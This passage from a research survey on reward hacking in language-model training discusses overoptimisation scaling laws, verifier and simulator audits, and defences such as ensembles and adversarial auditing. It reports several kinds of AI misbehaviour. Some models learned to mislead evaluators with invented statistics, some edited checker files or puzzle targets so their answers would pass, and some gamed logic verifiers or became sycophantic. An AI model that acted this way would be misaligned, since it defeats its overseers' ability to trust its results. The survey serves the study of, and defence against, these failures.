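The edit multiplies the bad responses' average advantage on those pairs by 1 − α. If the bad responses had scored 2 points higher on average, they would tie with the good ones at α = 1 and score 0.5 points lower at α = 1.25. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50, so every edited reward model penalises features it used to reward. A language model trained on the edited reward could learn the opposite exploit, such as adding excessive caveats because the reward penalises removing them.

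The next table shows the paper's results averaged over the eight reward models. The comparison method was to fine-tune each reward model on 157 exploit pairs mixed with 785 general pairs.

| Test pairs | Original error rate | After fine-tuning | After HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit types used for the edit | 37.7% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| Other exploit types | 20.1% | 17.9% | 19.1% |
| Hard comparisons in RM-Bench | 43.6% | 43.0% | 38.3% |

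HARVE worked much better than fine-tuning did on the exploits HARVE targeted, and slightly worse on the others. The RM-Bench gain is weaker evidence, because RM-Bench results helped to set α and one reward model accounts for about half of the gain. The paper's text also disagrees with its tables. The text reports a gain of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted types, but the table gives about 24. The text also reports gains on the other types for all eight models, but the tables show declines for three.

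Liu, Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the edited reward models in a training run, so their result stays at grade 2. A language model trained on the edited reward might find exploits outside the 13 types, possibly including some that the edit created.

### Audits of verifiers

To audit a verifier, researchers need a better judge of correctness than the verifier itself. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used human judges in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They studied τ-bench, in which a customer-service agent handles airline and retail requests. A program compares the final state of a mock database with the expected one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks and then judged whether the agent had succeeded.

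People judged 33% of the conversations with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of those with a reward of 0 to be successful. The agent's success rate with human customers was 63.6%. If these figures cover the same conversations, the program accepted about 62% of the conversations that people judged successful and about 66% of the rest. TPR − FPR would then be slightly negative, so by the formula for expected reward in the previous section, the reward would give no incentive to do what these customers counted as success.

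The customers' judgment is also imperfect, because they could not see everything in the database and may be happy with an agent that broke company policy. Some of the 33% may be requests that the agent rightly refused. Later audits also found faults in the tasks and rewards of this version of τ-bench. The figures therefore measure disagreement between two imperfect assessments. The agent had not trained on this reward during the study.

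Answer checkers can also accept a right answer that the model reached by luck. On a question with four options, a random guess passes 25% of the time. When Frick and colleagues used answer checkers to label responses, they discarded most questions on which fewer than 10% of the responses were correct, partly to avoid lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. Training on those questions with an answer checker would reward such guesses.

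A verifier that makes no errors in an audit can still make them in training. If it rejects all of 1,000 randomly chosen wrong responses, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a training run that produced 700,000 wrong responses of the same kind could reward up to 2,100 of them. The limit no longer applies once training changes what the model writes.

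### Comparing simulated users with real ones

The corresponding test for simulated outcomes compares the simulation with reality. Zhou and colleagues replaced the human customers with 31 language models in turn, keeping the agent and the tasks the same. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite. Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers often gave full order details at once, while a real customer might say only that they needed help with a return under the name Sarah.

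The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, at rates of up to 77.8% compared with 63.6%. The agent did not train on the simulators, so this gap alone is not gaming, but it does show where gaming could start. An agent trained with simulated customers who always volunteer the necessary details would lose little reward by never asking for them, and would then fail with people who don't volunteer them.

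Prompting did not fix the problem in a small trial of 50 tasks. When GPT-5-mini was told to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits moved closer to theirs, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users of a chatbot. A language model described each user's behavior, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters. They then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the clusters, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match.

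| Comparison with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to simulate users | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to simulate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, the furthest from real users | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, even the closest simulator was about nine times as far from real users as real users were from one another. UserLM-8b's result on writing should be treated with caution because the model's training data overlap with the test data. Combining simulators that behave differently reduced the gap between simulated and real users.

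The two studies differ on which simulators are realistic. HumanLM-opinion nearly matched the best simulator on coding in Mehri and colleagues' comparison, but scored 46.9 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' similarity index, where the best simulator scored 76.0. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's low success rates with the specialised simulators to those simulators' difficulty following complex role-play instructions. A good fidelity score on one task is therefore poor evidence that a simulator will give reliable rewards on another.

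### Backtests of user signals

A developer who wants to train on users' reactions usually needs a model that predicts them, and can backtest that model by checking its predictions against recorded reactions. The benchmark by Frick and colleagues includes a backtest with 16,038 votes from 6,120 people who compared answers from 20 language models. It scores a reward model on how well it predicts individual votes and reproduces the users' overall ranking of the 20 models.

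These scores can differ widely. Suppose users prefer model A to model B in 60% of comparisons, and a reward model always picks A. It gets 40% of the votes wrong but ranks the two models correctly. A high correlation between averages, such as the 0.95 Meta reported in its own backtest, therefore doesn't rule out many errors on single responses, which are what reinforcement learning rewards.

Simulated ratings can also fail when checked against people's ratings. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 read the conversations and rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, a gap of more than half the length of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task had succeeded.

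A backtest also uses users' approval as the ground truth. If users reward flattery, a model that predicts their reactions accurately will also reward flattery and score higher on the backtest as a result.

### Whether static scores predict training results

A reward model's benchmark score is a good predictor of how well it picks the best of several finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 responses to questions in maths, coding and other subjects. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

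Selection puts far less pressure on a reward model than training can. Choosing the best of 16 responses makes any particular response at most 16 times as likely, so an exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses would still appear less than once in 6,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update can build on the last. Selection can still cause overoptimisation, though. Frick and colleagues found that, on a set of programming problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew towards 32.

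The evidence on training is much less favourable. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models if they suited the training setup. Results dropped sharply, even for some of the top scorers, when the reward model came from a different model family or had been trained on different prompts. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any decline later in training.

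Frick and colleagues found that among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with people's ratings of the language models trained with those reward models. Liu, Yao and colleagues report that scores on their newer benchmark, RM-Bench, correlate strongly with PPO results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its benchmark correlates significantly better than others with the results of both selection and PPO. Malik and colleagues, however, found that scores on their own benchmark and others correlated weakly with training results.

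*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest of these training comparisons. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and measured improvement with a separate reward model. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The separate reward model may make some of the same errors as the other 13, but they report similar trends when a GPT model judged the results.

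Shang and colleagues' theory offers one explanation for why accuracy only weakly predicts training results. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but an error matters to training only if the model writes the response often enough and the reward function scores it above the model's current average. Some errors help training. In one simulation, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. With these correct rewards, training first settled on the mediocre response, which was more common at the start, and stalled there. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, training went straight to the best one, even though a static test would have scored this reward function lower. Shang and colleagues also built a version of accuracy that ignores errors on responses rewarded below the model's average. It usually predicted training results better, though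 still weakly.

Shang and colleagues prove that reward errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely change the outcome of training. However, the probability threshold falls exponentially with training time, so the theory does not make rare exploits safe to ignore. With rewards between −1 and 1, response features of length 1, and an allowed change of 1 percentage point in the model's output probabilities, the guarantee after one unit of idealised training time covers exploits that start out rarer than about one response in 2.2 million. After two units, it covers only those rarer than about one in 49 billion.

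## Training experiments with learned reward models

Human judgement would be the natural independent measure for training runs, but tracking a run closely takes more labels than most researchers can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) solved this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Many later experiments use the same design.

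### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold score throughout.

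They optimised with reinforcement learning (PPO) and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The experiment is at grade 4 because the researchers kept optimising after the gold score peaked.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 candidates, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 candidates, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34).

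### The overoptimisation formulas

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting model follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If a fraction u of the starting model's responses have a lower proxy score than a given response, picking the best of n multiplies that response's probability by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the picked responses, which equals the formula above if no two responses tie.

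Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises and β how soon it starts to fall. R is zero for the starting model, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

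Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × e^(α/β − 1).

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. These values are illustrative.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
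| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 147 to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computation and reduces the gain by a third. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 nats and falls back to zero at 54.6 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is known to be wrong for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at the starting point.

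Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the language model's gold score could rise further before it began to fall. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. A language model five times larger gained less from the training because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

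Reinforcement learning also produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same rise in proxy score. A divergence of 10 nats therefore reflects different amounts of optimisation pressure under the two methods, so KL is a fair measure of that pressure only when comparing runs that use the same method.

Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy score still brings 0.75 points of gold score on average, so the expected gold score keeps rising. The theorem by Kwa and colleagues on independent, light-tailed errors supports the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that extra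 length no longer helps.

That diagnosis suggests collecting fresh labels during training. If a run covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the formula predicts that the gold score will be higher by β × d × log k. In the reinforcement learning example, adding a second proxy would raise the score from 1.36 to 2.30 at the distance where it peaked with one proxy. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up.

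### How much data a given amount of pressure needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In an idealised model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the improvement in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

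where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. With σ = 1, p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 6.4. A budget of 4 nats then allows an improvement of up to 2.8. Any budget above 6.4 nats allows up to 3.6, so the rest of the budget buys only a greater risk of overoptimisation.

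Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that selection could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that range. The slow growth is more certain than its exact form, because for the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M 99.0%. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of finished responses that imitates reinforcement learning, but did not train a language model against the proxies.

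### What a gold model cannot show

A gold-model experiment judges answers by the gold model's score, whether or not they are correct. On the riddle, whose correct answer is "A sponge", the candidate that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 was a sentence about a pothole letting in water and damaging vehicles. The gold model gave this wrong answer 0.55, more than it gave "A sponge", so the experiment counted it as an improvement.

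Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that a gold reward model, rather than people, supplies the labels. Their curves measure the gap between a proxy and those labels, but not the gap between labels and what people want, which arises partly because people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be good. The gold model may also share errors with its proxies, in which case the experiment would count exploiting those errors as improvement.

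### When people judge the results

To study how labels differ from the goals they stand for, researchers need tasks with known answers and evaluators who don't know those answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program for a competition-style problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

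The evaluators were 35 people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with programming experience. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from before or after PPO training. They earned more for correct judgements.

For question answering, the researchers trained with two learned reward models in separate runs. One imitated human judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of task. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they used what this report calls a verifier, which rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. These were much like the tests that people had written in a pilot study.

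| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

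The evaluators tried as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained with correctness itself as the reward, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed reward is a likelier cause than PPO.

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. In one case, it made up quotations with precise economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually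 failed the evaluator's first test.

This is stronger evidence about human goals than any gold-model curve, though it comes from language models of about 7 billion parameters and people working under time limits. It is grade 3 evidence because the researchers measured the model before and after one course of training and didn't vary the optimization pressure.

### Ensembles of reward models

The oldest defence discussed here is to train several reward models and rely on their scores only where they agree. Suppose three reward models give a response scores of 3, 3 and −3. The average is 1, and a cautious method lowers it further because the scores differ. If all three models overrate long answers, however, a padded answer might score 3, 3 and 3, and the method would not lower its reward.

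*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of reward model ensembles. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2024) found that ensembles reduced gaming in the gold-model design. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) found that training still exploited features that every model in the ensemble overrated.

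Ono and colleagues then ran the Coste method with three reward models. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model rated above a human-written reference answer. Standard training is a variant of GRPO, and the last column shows results for Ono and colleagues' own method.

| Task and language model | Before RL | Standard training | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
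| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than standard training on all four summary tests. It did better on both instruction tests, but only returned the model to about its starting performance. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable, but using larger members didn't fix the Pythia 1B result.

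Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, got better results from a plain average of several reward models. On Llama-3.1-8B, training with a single reward model raised the sycophancy rate (how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 34.1% to 67.6%. Training with the ensemble raised it to 49.8%, about half the increase. In both studies the attacker was ordinary training, which raises whatever reward it receives. Neither study tested the ensemble against an attacker built to find errors that the members share.

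### Ignoring rewards that a small change would reverse

SignCert-PO, the method in the last column, needs only one reward model. It computes each response's advantage as the reward minus the group average, as in GRPO. If a slight change to the reward model would flip the advantage's sign, the method gives that reward less weight.

The calculation uses the reward model's last layer, the same one that HARVE edits. Let A be a response's advantage and D the distance between its hidden state and the group's average hidden state. The smallest change to the last layer's weights that flips the sign is

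Δ = |A| / D

and the method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. Take two responses with an advantage of 0.5, one at a distance of 1 from the average and the other at a distance of 5. Their Δ values are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its advantage. The second gets a multiplier of −1, so training pushes the model away from a response that the reward model liked. An unusual hidden state counts against a response unless its reward is unusual too.

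SignCert-PO's gains were largest where standard training did badly. On Pythia 1B, it raised the win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%. On Qwen2.5 1.5B summaries, it did not improve the win rate, while another method that regularises towards familiar behaviour reached 78.3%. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the win rate as judged by the gold model, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

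The reward model was again tested only against ordinary training, but the researchers did increase the optimization pressure by cutting the KL penalty to a tenth of its usual value. The gold score then collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO. The formula also suggests that SignCert-PO does little to correct errors when the reward model is confidently wrong, because the advantage and Δ are then both large.

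### Steering training away from sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward. A wrong answer with one odd piece of formatting may score very highly, while nearly identical answers score poorly. Real quality should change more gradually. Their method therefore maximises

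expected reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

The gradient is the direction in which changing the model's weights raises the reward fastest, and its length measures how quickly the reward rises in that direction. To apply the penalty, the method computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one set-up, this lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is short compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

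The researchers tested gradient regularisation on an instruction-following task, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results. For a Qwen2.5 model of 3 billion parameters, the win rate against reference answers was 44.2% with no regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. Its advantage over the KL penalty was under 2 percentage points for the two smaller models. The researchers stopped these runs early based on the win rate, so the results don't show what longer training would have done.

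The largest effect came when a small language model, instead of a reward model, judged maths answers. When trained without a KL penalty or gradient regularisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It ended at 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

A simpler related method, reference resets, keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with the current version of the model being trained. In a gold-model test on summaries, resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% but left Qwen2.5 1.5B's at about 82%.

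All of these runs used ordinary training. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also point out that their method could encourage gaming where the reward is wrong across a broad, flat region. A reward model that gives every long answer a high score might be such a case, since small edits to a long answer leave it long. Several of the same researchers developed SignCert-PO, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

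### An attacker that adapts to the defence

Adversarial Reward Auditing, by Beigi and colleagues, is the only defence here that includes an attacker trained to get past it. In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's hidden state and estimates the probability that each response is genuine. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit, and the Auditor keeps training on the Hacker's newest exploits.

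In the second stage, a fresh copy of the language model trains on

reward × (Auditor's probability)^γ

With γ = 2, a response's reward of 4 falls to 3.24 if the Auditor assigns a 90% probability that the response is genuine, and to 0.16 if it assigns a 20% probability.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Code gaming means writing code that exploits visible tests without solving the problem. Adv-RM is an earlier method that retrains the reward model on responses that an ensemble disagrees about.

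| Training | Sycophancy | Average length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 tokens | 43.7% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 tokens | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 tokens | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

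With the defence, sycophancy and response length ended close to their values before training, but code gaming was still almost five times as common. The model also solved slightly more held-out programming problems than one trained with plain PPO (38.4% against 37.1%), so the defence didn't work by suppressing useful learning.

These results are weaker evidence about adaptive attacks than the design suggests. Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor before the second stage, reasoning that it has already faced a stronger opponent. The figures therefore come from ordinary training against a fixed defence. The frozen Auditor is a learned scorer, so longer training could produce responses that it wrongly rates as trustworthy, just as training against a reward model produces responses that the model overrates.

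Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length worked well on the other, but they scored only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, when transferred between either of those and code gaming. Wen and colleagues also found poor transfer in a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on programs that ordinary training had made misleading.

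### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some methods don't use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs of responses that people have compared and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. Because no separate network scores new text, errors in such a network can't cause any decline in response quality.

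Direct alignment algorithms show the same decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred a trained model's answers to those in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not eliminate the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

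One reason is that the training objective depends only on the responses in the pairs. It can widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses by making both less likely, which shifts probability to text outside the pairs. Defences built for reward models may not help. When Ackermann and colleagues added reference resets to DPO, win rates rose or fell by less than 2 percentage points.

### Which results hold on newer models

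Learned reward models have the longest record of grade 4 experiments because a second reward model is a convenient independent measure. It can score any response at any point in a run, so researchers can train far beyond the peak and still measure the goal as the experiment defines it. A panel of people can't rate thousands of responses at every checkpoint, and most simulated outcomes have no larger, trusted simulator to check them against. Researchers have also had the gold-model design since 2022.

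The basic finding also appears in newer models. Ono and colleagues saw the proxy score rise while the gold score collapsed on Pythia 1B, and Beigi and colleagues saw reward and real performance diverge in the same way on Llama-3.1-8B. Aouad and colleagues used the most recent models, but only for selection and reweighting. The formulas for trained language models are still based mainly on the GPT-3 experiments, with support from direct preference methods. The benefit of ensembles has been less consistent. The human evidence from Wen and colleagues comes from Llama 2 and an early DeepSeek coding model.

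The smooth curve may not describe every exploit either. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, overlong answers followed the usual pattern of an early peak and a slow decline. Sycophancy appeared only after long training. Code gaming appeared abruptly, and real performance then fell below that of the starting model. Gao and colleagues thought their laws might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, but that the models they tested were too weak to do so.

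## Training experiments with answer checkers and test suites

Although padding and flattery don't help, a wrong answer can pass an answer checker if it meets whatever condition the program tests. Training experiments differ in how much this matters. In some, models learn to produce such answers almost every time, while in others, training with a faulty checker works nearly as well as training with a sound one.

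### Listing answers instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model must write a general rule that accounts for the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with an answer key, and accepts it if every direction is correct. A bare list, such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east", can therefore pass even though it contains no general rule.

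A stricter check, called isomorphic verification, catches such lists by renaming every train and car while keeping colours, lengths and other attributes the same. It then applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still gives the right directions, but a list fails because it refers to a train 0 that no longer exists. An answer that passes the loose check but fails the strict one counts as a shortcut.

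Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the loose check and the other with the strict check. They scored both copies with both checks throughout training. For the copy trained on the loose check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The loose score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained on the strict check, the gap stayed near zero.

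Each check had only one training run. The strict check can also be gamed, because renaming doesn't change attributes. An answer that just lists a full description of each eastbound train would still pass, and neither score would reveal the exploit.

The researchers also gave 1,000 puzzles to finished models. GPT-5 nano used shortcuts on 368 of them and GPT-5 on 4. GPT-5 mini used shortcuts on none at its lowest reasoning setting and on 83 at its highest. Eight models that the researchers classed as not trained with verifiable rewards used no shortcuts, although this classification is presumed for OpenAI's models. Training with verifiable rewards doesn't always produce shortcuts. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 had such training and used none, while its successor OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, used them on 13 puzzles.

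### How a few bad examples can seed gaming

A model that can edit files can game the reward more directly, by changing the check itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small environment based on the Countdown number game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that contains the puzzle and the file that contains the code for checking the answer. The training reward depends on whether the check passes. A separate score, not used in training, tests the model's expression against the original puzzle. A response that passes the check without solving the original puzzle counts as gaming. The researchers planted the exploit, so the experiment is at grade 4.

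Only two of eight open models learned to game the check when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that passed the check, which is common practice. But o4-mini had sometimes tampered with the files when it couldn't solve a puzzle. These solutions also passed, and made up about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200.

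After fine-tuning, the models still almost never gamed the check. Reinforcement learning then led several models to start exploiting it within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not gamed the check without the fine-tuning, eventually gamed it on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely next token, and on 85.0% with ordinary sampling. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero despite fine-tuning on the same examples, and some smaller models stayed below 20%.

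A second experiment kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained gaming. After reinforcement learning, the gaming rate in Qwen2.5-3B was about 19% with a 5% share and roughly 45% to 52% with shares of 10% and 20%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rate was about 80% with all three shares, but gaming began sooner with larger shares.

The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always changed the checking code. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to game the reward through reinforcement learning alone instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

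Gaming then spread to tasks outside the training environment. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A monitoring model flagged solutions that merely reproduced the expected results of the visible tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after both stages of training, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. The monitor's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so the increases are more certain than the exact rates.

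### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Wrong programs can also pass a test suite without any tampering. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks often used for training, has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models with either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward and kept everything else the same. He preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

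Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model. About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra tests. A wrong program that passed the original tests once would pass them every time, so these errors were persistent, unlike random noise.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five runs per test suite and no KL penalty. Models trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than models trained on the comparison suite. But on 292 other tasks, scored with extra tests, they did 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest loss that would count as benign.

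The share of rewarded programs counted as hacked also stayed flat, at about 15%, though Zhang gives a figure of 8.8% elsewhere in the paper without explaining the difference. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs counted as hacked in the main experiment and found real bugs in 48%. The rest included correct programs that failed because of faults in the extra tests.

Training does not seem to have taught the models these mistakes. Zhang compared the wrong outputs of trained and untrained models on 11 tasks that repeatedly produced false positives. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, so the model was not repeating a template.

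In 11.9% of GRPO groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong programs received positive weight. In the other groups with false positives, right and wrong accepted programs earned the same reward, so training couldn't distinguish between them.

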